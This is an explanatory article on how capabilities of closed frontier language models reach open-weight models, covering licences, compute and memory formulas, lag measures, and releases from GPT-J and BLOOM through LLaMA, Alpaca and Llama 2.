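# How frontier AI capabilities reach open-weight models, from GPT-3 to reasoning models

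## Open weights, paid APIs and what counts as access

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Its abilities are stored in billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets by training. Since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, new abilities have usually appeared first in paid services and later in models that anyone can download. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers (OpenAI, 2024). On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and reported performance on par with o1 (DeepSeek, 2025).

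### What a download adds to an API

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture, the fixed plan of its calculation, to produce an output from an input. A model is open-weight if other people can download its weights and run it, whatever the licence and whether or not the data and code are public. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

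Programs reach a closed model through an API, an interface for sending text to a hosted model and getting text back. The model's developer charges by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The developer also sets the terms of use, and the customer never receives the weights. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it limited ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers to 30 messages a week, then raised the limit to 50 five days later. Through the API, it offered the model only to customers in its top usage tier, capped them at 20 requests a minute, and left out several ordinary features, including function calling, which lets a model trigger outside programs. Some developers also use their APIs to sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, but the altered weights normally stay on the developer's machines.

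Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without sending prompts to anyone else, and can modify it by training it further. A downloaded copy keeps working and nobody can recall it, whereas customers lose a closed model when its developer retires it. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository, which covers a large Chinese model of July 2026, grants most users the right to copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the software free of charge. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short permissive licence long used for ordinary software, and added that users may train other models on the outputs of its API, a practice called distillation. As Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions, the freedom to modify a model has the drawback that users can remove its guardrails.

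Many people also use open-weight models through an API, because other companies download the weights and sell access to the models. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, Willison (2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) counted seven providers already offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. These providers' customers depend on a host, as customers of a closed model do, but they can switch hosts or run the model themselves.

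### Open weights and open source

Developers often describe open-weight models as open source; DeepSeek's announcement called R1 "fully open-source". The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires more than open weights. People must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold training data that it cannot share, but must describe where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list any training data that others could obtain publicly or buy.

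Almost none of the well-known open models meets that last requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition and found that none includes the data recipe. The audit covers only notable releases, though, and the same report describes a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) draws the line in much the same place, listing Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu's GLM under open weights and keeping "open source" for research families such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all.

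The European Open Source AI Index grades each model's data, weights, code, documentation and licences separately, rather than drawing a single line between open and closed. It finds that very little of Llama is open apart from the weights, which it calls "the most inscrutable component".

Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can train the model further but cannot rebuild it, and cannot directly check whether the training set included questions from a public test. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that the original developer's choices become defaults for everyone downstream. These are real losses for auditors and researchers, but they matter less for the spread of capabilities to users, since the weights alone are enough to run the model at its full ability. A rival developer, however, needs to know how to produce such a model. Along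 with R1's weights, DeepSeek released a technical report on its method, a kind of disclosure that neither "open weights" nor "open source" describes.

### How a model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters after each batch to make the right token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If a program can check the result, as with the answer to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests, the check can supply the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.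 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to make good use of its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

Pretraining, the first stage, uses nearly all the text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, attributes about 8.2 trillion of the roughly 8.5 trillion training tokens to pretraining. The rest are used in later stages, which include several rounds of reinforcement learning for instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety. A developer can publish the weights from any stage, and others can continue training from them.

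Many large open models are mixtures of experts. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture of experts divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper about running the model efficiently, describes how the model chooses among them. A small component called the router takes the 7,168 numbers that represent the current token and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each expert. It then adds a correction specific to each expert and picks the sixteen experts with the highest sums. The correction, which in designs like this is usually meant to spread work evenly, affects only which experts are chosen. The original scores, rescaled, determine how much each chosen expert contributes. Two further experts process every token.

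The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, less than 4%, are active for any one token. The active parameters determine the computation per token, but running the model takes enough memory for all 2.8 trillion, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter, and reducing this to 8 or 4 saves space but loses some precision. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the instruction-tuning stage onward so that the model could adapt to the rounding. The company had already described the savings in memory and delay from 4-bit weights as "lossless" in the model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, though that is a vendor's description of its own product.

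### Two formulas for compute and memory

A standard approximation gives the cost of training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token. About two of these, one multiplication and one addition, go into making the model's prediction. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters.

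For a hypothetical dense model with 2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A single chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish training in about 35 days.

For a mixture-of-experts model, "parameters" here means active parameters. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. Using the active figure, its pretraining comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists for the original GPT-4. The formula fits pretraining best. In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate its attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token generated, and many of those attempts may contribute little to its training.

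Memory is simpler:

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

All parameters count this time, active or not, so the invented model needs 2 billion × 2 bytes = 4 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, and 1 GB at 4 bits. For Kimi K3, at half a byte per parameter, the formula gives 1.4 terabytes, while Willison reported a download of 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference probably comes from the scaling factors that 4-bit formats store beside each block of weights, and from parts of the model kept at higher precision. The formula therefore gives a minimum. A running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

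### Lag at release and catch-up time

Claims that open models are "months behind" are based on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, or from composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks. The frontier at a given date is the best score any publicly available model has reached by then.

Lag at release is the time between the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached an open model's score or higher (T) and the date the open model's weights were released (D). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes it as gap = D − T. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a measure of this kind to put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Catch-up time runs from the first closed model of a new kind to the first open model that matches it.

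The two measures can differ even for the same pair of models. R1 crossed several benchmark thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, and *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at 4.3 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that R1 was 12.1 points behind the closed leader on a composite of reasoning tests, and that the initial gap closed only with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The figures are compatible because the formula for lag counts from T, the release date of the first closed model to score at least as high as the open model. An open model that scores somewhat below o1-preview therefore still has its lag counted from o1-preview's release, provided that no earlier closed model matched the open model's score.

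Someone choosing a model today can use the lag to estimate the age of the closed model that an open one can replace. Catch-up time is more useful to a developer or a government that wants to know how long a new capability will be available only through an API. Both measures can mislead. The lag can be short even when the best closed model is well ahead. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, as yaroslavvb notes, while the best closed model scored 60. Catch-up time depends on a judgment about which model began a new kind, and it can't yet be measured for the newest closed models because no open model has matched them.

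### What access depends on

Whether a capability has reached a person or firm depends on whether they have the weights, a licence to use them, and the hardware, money and skill to run the model. They can lack any one of these while having the rest.

Developers sometimes announce an open model before they release it, and Mozilla's ranking has a separate label for weights promised but not yet released. Once the weights are out, the licence determines who may use them and for what. Epoch AI classifies open weights by whether their use is unrestricted, restricted or non-commercial only. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires businesses that sell access to hosted models and have group revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use, though purely internal use is exempt. This clause does not restrict most users, but it still matters to those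 without the hardware to run the model, because they usually reach it through the large hosting companies that the clause covers.

Kimi K3's weights alone would fill twenty accelerator chips with 80 GB of memory each. Smaller models need less memory but are less capable. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three points below it.

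Everyone else pays a host to run the model, so their access depends on the price per token. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 at release. For Kimi K3, Willison found that most hosts charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot AI, so having a choice of hosts did not at first lower the price. Hosts also differ in quality. Faulty set-ups can slightly degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect, according to *How far behind are open models*.

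Skill is harder to measure. In a 2026 survey that the research firm SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the difference to tooling rather than the models' ability, and the answers partly support this, since only 17% of developers complained that performance was not good enough. But the most common complaint in Mozilla's table, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing. Developers also complained about maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deploying, hosting or scaling a model (23%). A team with enough money can avoid some of these problems by paying a host, but it then depends on someone else's API again.

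## GPT-3: from the first copies to LLaMA, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and opened an API to it the next month. GPT-3 is a base model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself, and over the next three years several other groups tried to build an equivalent that people could download.

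### Learning a task from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. To get a translation, for instance, a user types several English words with their French equivalents, then one more English word, and the model continues the pattern. They called this few-shot learning and typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They also tested prompts with a single example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

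Their results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, show how examples affect accuracy. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that the answer must be exactly one word and must end the sentence, so a language model also gives some probability to longer continuations. Without examples, GPT-3 got 76.2% right. A single example was not enough to establish the pattern, and accuracy fell to 72.5%. With a set of fill-in-the-blank examples it reached 86.4%, against 68.0% for the best earlier system. The same few-shot format lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the family, with 125 million parameters, by almost 20 points. Brown and colleagues found across many tasks that larger models gained more from examples, which gave anyone hoping to replicate GPT-3 a reason to match its size.

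GPT-3 beat fine-tuned systems on some tests but not others. Given examples, it answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, more than a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents. On Natural Questions, which asks for finer detail from Wikipedia, it scored 29.9%, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 36.6%. It did poorly on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, although Brown and colleagues estimated that this changed few scores by much. The advance was that a single model could attempt all these tasks, and users could give it a new one by typing a prompt.

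### Access by application and by the token

OpenAI opened the API as a private beta on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Developers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each app before launch, asking how open-ended and risky it was, how the developer would deal with misuse and who the end users were. Academics could apply through a separate programme, which started with a very small number of researchers and drew tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Its content rules still barred political campaigning, adult material, spam, malware and hate speech.

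OpenAI also gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The income would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the API, but could do nothing about misuse of a downloaded copy.

OpenAI's API prices became public in September 2020, when the independent writer and researcher Gwern Branwen posted them on Reddit, as Synced (2020) reported. TNW's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap* (2020) lists the plans that took effect on 1 October. The free tier ended after 100,000 tokens or three months, whichever came first. The $100 monthly plan included 2 million tokens and charged 8 cents for each additional 1,000, while the $400 plan included 10 million and charged 6 cents. Larger customers had to ask for a quote.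 A million tokens therefore cost between $40 and $80, depending on the plan and the volume.

Few-shot prompts were expensive. OpenAI billed for the prompt as well as the answer, and the customer had to send the examples again with every request. At 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, 1,500 tokens of examples added 9 cents to each request, so sorting 10,000 letters this way would cost at least $900.

By 2022 OpenAI was charging by model size, from 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the largest, to 0.08 cents for Ada, the smallest. *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (2022) announced that these prices would fall to 2 cents and 0.04 cents on 1 September, and attributed the cuts to more efficient models. One customer who replied to the announcement pointed to cheaper rivals, but open models were probably only a small part of that competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*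 mentions that a company called Eteria was preparing to host BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, for 4 cents per 1,000 tokens. That was less than Davinci's old price but twice its new one, and Eteria still had a waiting list.

### EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

The first serious attempt at an open copy of GPT-3 came from EleutherAI, an informal research collective formed in 2020 for that purpose. EleutherAI released GPT-J-6B on 9 June 2021, according to noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*, almost exactly a year after OpenAI opened its API. Although it had only 6 billion parameters, it was the largest publicly available GPT-3-style model at the time, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-J* page.

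Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki trained GPT-J on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of English text and code. The model card on Hugging Face lists the training compute as 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which agrees with the 6 × parameters × tokens formula and is about a twentieth of GPT-3's. Google donated the computing time on a cluster of its TPU chips, and training took about five weeks, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). The Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. The weight file in EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* repository is 24.2 GB because it stores each parameter in 32 bits. At 16 bits, the model needs about 12 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

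OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and GPT-J roughly matched the one closest to it in size. According to its model card, GPT-J scored 69.7% on LAMBADA, against 70.3% for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and 66.1% against 67.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a story. The full GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA and 78.9% on HellaSwag. OpenAI's figures come from its own test set-up, so differences of a point or so mean little, but the gap between GPT-J and the full GPT-3 is too large for the set-up to explain.

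In February 2022 EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model, described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). EleutherAI trained it on 96 Nvidia A100 chips for 1,830 hours. The training took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 470 billion tokens in total, for which the formula gives about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. EleutherAI again chose a permissive licence, and also released copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps so that others could study how it learned. To run the model cheaply, the paper recommended two RTX 3090 Ti gaming cards or one workstation card. Either option provides 48 GB of memory.

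In Black and colleagues' tests without examples, GPT-NeoX-20B fell between the two largest GPT-3 models on sale. It answered 25.9% of TriviaQA questions, against 19.6% for Curie, which they took to be the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and 40.9% for Davinci. On LAMBADA it scored 72.0%, against 69.3% for Curie and 75.2% for Davinci. It did well at arithmetic for its size and subtracted two-digit numbers more reliably than Davinci. Black and colleagues thought the amount of mathematics in the Pile might explain this. Giving it five examples per question raised its average score by about 6 points. They could not say whether GPT-3 would have gained as much in the same tests, because they could not afford to run it with five examples per question at OpenAI's per-token price.

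Black and colleagues argued that releasing the weights would add little to the race for more capable models. The organisations competing hardest already had stronger ones, and Black and colleagues thought the most valuable knowledge was that scaling up worked at all, which OpenAI had made public in 2020. They expected the release mainly to help researchers with less money.

### OPT-175B and BLOOM

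In May 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3's API opened, Meta announced OPT-175B, the first downloadable model as large as GPT-3. Meta's researchers deliberately followed GPT-3's design and most of its training settings (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Their corpus held about 180 billion tokens, but they planned to train on 300 billion, so they would have used much of the text twice. If they completed the planned training, it took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as the formula gives for GPT-3.

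The run used 992 A100 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times in two months and to replace more than 100 machines. Several times the training error rose sharply, and the team had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with smaller adjustments to its weights. They published their logbook of these problems along with their code. The logbook was probably as useful to other developers as the model's weights, since accounts of large training runs seldom included the failures.

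Meta restricted access to the weights more than EleutherAI had. It let people download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but gave out the 175-billion version only on request, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, under a non-commercial licence. At 16 bits per parameter, the 175-billion version's weights are 350 GB, so those researchers needed at least five 80 GB chips to load them.

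Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B performed much like GPT-3 on average. Zhang and colleagues found that the two roughly matched on ten tasks and OPT was worse on three, while results on a few small test sets were too erratic to interpret. With examples, OPT's average fell somewhat behind GPT-3's. OPT was better at recognising hate speech but also more likely to write toxic text, and the researchers attributed both results partly to the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training data. They thought the technology was not ready for commercial use.

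BLOOM, which followed in July 2022, had 176 billion parameters. Hundreds of researchers built it through BigScience, a collaboration that Hugging Face started with language researchers in France, and a French public grant paid for the computing. The researchers wanted a model that was not mainly English, and collected 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). Training took three and a half months on 384 A100 chips. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-3.

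Anyone, including businesses, could download BLOOM, but its Responsible AI License forbids a list of harmful uses, so the license does not meet the open-source requirement to allow use for any purpose. The weights need about as much memory as OPT's. The BLOOM team evaluated the model on HELM, a set of English tests from Stanford, and found it about level with the original Davinci and behind a later version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

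### Why the same size was not the same service

By then, OpenAI mainly sold that later version. In November 2021 it was already offering "Instruct Series" models, which followed requests better, and in January 2022 it made them the default in the API. People who downloaded OPT or BLOOM therefore got an equivalent of the original GPT-3, which OpenAI's customers were moving away from.

The difference was obvious in use. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B did not work well when given direct instructions or blunt questions. As a base model, it tended to continue an instruction as if it were the opening of a dialogue, instead of following it. Skilled users could get around this by writing a prompt that the answer would naturally continue, but most users could not or didn't want to.

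OpenAI had dealt with the problem by training GPT-3 further. In its 2022 InstructGPT study, contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Other contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By this measure, the tuning improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. However, it added little knowledge, and the comparison was based on the kind of request that customers sent in.

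Many of the sample requests had come from those customers, through the API. Open developers had no such service or record of what people ask for. BigScience tuned BLOOM on 83 existing research datasets in 46 languages, which its volunteers had rewritten as instructions. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, did better than BLOOM on tasks it had not been trained on. But the datasets covered standard research exercises, such as judging the sentiment of a review, while OpenAI's users wanted emails, plans and explanations. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, widened the gap, and the GPT-J model card now warns users not to expect the model to respond as ChatGPT does.

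### How much text a model needs

The copies also repeated GPT-3's mistake of using too little training text for the model's size. In 2020 OpenAI had relied on its own earlier study of scaling, which favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 1.7 per parameter, and OPT and BLOOM stayed close to that ratio.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the ratio by training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they concluded that a developer with a larger budget should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. They reached this result in several ways, one of which was to fit a formula to the models' error, or loss:

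loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. With a fixed compute budget C = 6 × N × D, a larger model shrinks the second term but leaves fewer tokens, which enlarges the third. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both the parameters and the tokens.

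The experiments also suggested a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the budget formula gives C = 120 × N². For GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the best size is then about 51 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, so GPT-3 was more than three times too large for its budget. To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

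*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the constants in the published formula did not fit it well. The published margins of error were also far too narrow for the number of models. New estimates of the constants brought the exponents closer to one half, which supports the advice to scale model size and training data equally.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use can do better with a smaller model trained on much more text. Such a model needs more training compute to reach the same quality but less compute for each token it generates. GPT-J had already been trained on 66 tokens per parameter before DeepMind published the rule.

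### LLaMA-13B beside GPT-3

Meta took this approach with LLaMA, a family of four base models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available text. The LLaMA team argued that the most useful model at a given quality is the cheapest to run, even if another is cheaper to train.

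The formulas for compute and memory, with two operations per parameter for each generated token, show how different LLaMA-13B is from GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 77 |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Compute per generated token | 350 billion FLOP | 26 billion FLOP |
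| Memory for weights at 16 bits | 350 GB | 26 GB |
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 87.5 GB | 6.5 GB |

LLaMA-13B used a quarter of GPT-3's training compute and needs about a thirteenth of its memory. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, LLaMA-13B's training compute would have gone to a model of about 25 billion parameters, trained on half a trillion tokens. Meta made its model about half that size, which roughly halves the compute needed to generate each token.

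According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and the 65-billion-parameter model is competitive with Chinchilla and with PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters. Many of the wins over GPT-3 were narrow. LLaMA-13B scored 79.2% on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 78.9%, and lost on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, by 80.1% to 81.0%. The margin was wider on MMLU, at 46.9% to 43.9%. These comparisons do not separate the effects of more text, better-filtered text and small design improvements since 2020. They also use OpenAI's published scores for the original base model, so they show that an open model had caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020 nearly three years later, but not how it compared with ChatGPT.

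### The leak, and LLaMA on ordinary machines

Meta had researchers apply for LLaMA's weights, decided case by case, and allowed only non-commercial research. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) recounts that about a week after applications opened, a 4chan user posted a link from which anyone could download the files. On 4 March one enthusiast reported running the 7-billion-parameter model in about 22 GB of graphics memory, which is what a top gaming card offers.

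The leak let people obtain LLaMA's weights without Meta's approval, but it did not give them permission to use them. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the episode, remarked that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's terms. It still considered openness beneficial overall, citing BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B as releases that had so far done more good than harm. A company's engineers could try LLaMA on their own machines in an afternoon, but the company could not lawfully build a product on it.

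On 10 March 2023 the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a computer's CPU, without a graphics card. It first converts the weights to 4 bits each. The early version split them into groups of 32 and stored one scaling factor per group. Multiplying a weight's 4-bit number by its group's factor gave a value close to the original. Including the scaling factors, LLaMA-13B took up about 8 GB and LLaMA-7B about 4 GB, so both fit in a good laptop's memory.

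Speed then depends mostly on how fast the machine can read its memory, because it has to read all the weights for every token. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most about 12 tokens a second from an 8 GB model, which is faster than most people read. A 4-bit model of GPT-3's size would need about 90 GB and produce about one token a second on the same machine, if it fitted in memory. OpenAI's argument in 2020 that only larger companies could run such models depended on their size, and LLaMA-13B was small enough that the argument no longer applied.

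Changing a model takes far more memory than running it. With the usual methods, the training program keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter: the weight itself, a more precise copy, the latest adjustment and two running averages of past adjustments. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, that is over 100 GB. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft had published in 2021, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. A typical block of weights in that model is a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W, and only these need the extra memory for training.

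The correction can't express every possible change to W, but it is usually enough to teach a model a format or a manner of answering, and the resulting file is small enough to email. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were using LoRA to tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in a few hours on a single gaming graphics card.

### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

Many of them were following a method from Stanford. On 13 March 2023 a group there announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that followed instructions. OpenAI had hired people to write examples for this kind of training. The Stanford group instead took 175 instructions with answers that other researchers had written by hand, gave samples of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a tuned descendant of GPT-3, and asked for more of the same kind. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 in API fees.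 Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 chips, which would have cost under $100 to rent.

Five students on the project then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test was small, its judges were developers of the model, and its instructions were similar to those used in training. The group also warned that Alpaca often stated falsehoods fluently. But Alpaca had cost only about $600 to make, and its near tie with a commercial model drew a great deal of attention. Other groups were soon training LLaMA on conversations people had copied from ChatGPT. The Stanford group published its data and code but at first held back the trained weights while it talked to Meta. OpenAI's terms also forbade customers to use its outputs to develop competing models.

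In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examined how much such models had learned by imitation. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, a result much like Stanford's. But on factual, coding and problem-solving tests with checkable answers, the imitators scored hardly better than their base models. Training on more of ChatGPT's output did not improve these scores and sometimes lowered them, while starting from a larger base model improved them a good deal.

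The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's tone, tidy structure and willingness to follow instructions. Answers in that style look authoritative, and crowd workers with a few minutes per question often can't tell when the facts are wrong. Fine-tuning on confident answers also teaches a model to sound confident whether or not it learned the relevant fact in pretraining. This casts doubt on Alpaca's tie with text-davinci-003, since the Stanford students judged answers in much the same way. Imitation did work for a narrow skill. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in one factual test, scores on that test rose clearly. Their negative result was about copying a general assistant from a broad sample of its conversations. Later work on copying step-by-step reasoning had a different outcome.

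They concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a stronger base model, because others could not match that strength by copying its outputs. But if two groups had equally good base models, either could cheaply reproduce the other's style without paying people to write examples. Progress in open models in 2023 therefore depended on who would pay to pretrain better base models and release them. Meta had already announced in the LLaMA paper that it planned larger models trained on more text.

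## GPT-4: Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Meta's later reversals

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eighteen days after Meta announced LLaMA. In the technical report, OpenAI gave scores on many exams and benchmarks but withheld the model's size, design, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Developers of open models now aimed to match both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for most of the next two years Meta made the best-known attempts.

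### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and a chat model. Unlike LLaMA, it came with a licence that let most businesses use it. Meta trained all three sizes on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). For the largest, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than three times GPT-3's training compute and about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The run took 1.72 million A100-hours, or about five weeks on 2,000 chips. The weights need 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, so a hobbyist could run the 4-bit version on two large gaming cards.

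The *Llama 2* paper sets the base model beside the scores that OpenAI had published for its own models:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 56.8% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 29.9% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

Llama 2 was level with GPT-3.5 on general knowledge and simple mathematics, well behind it at programming, and nowhere near GPT-4.

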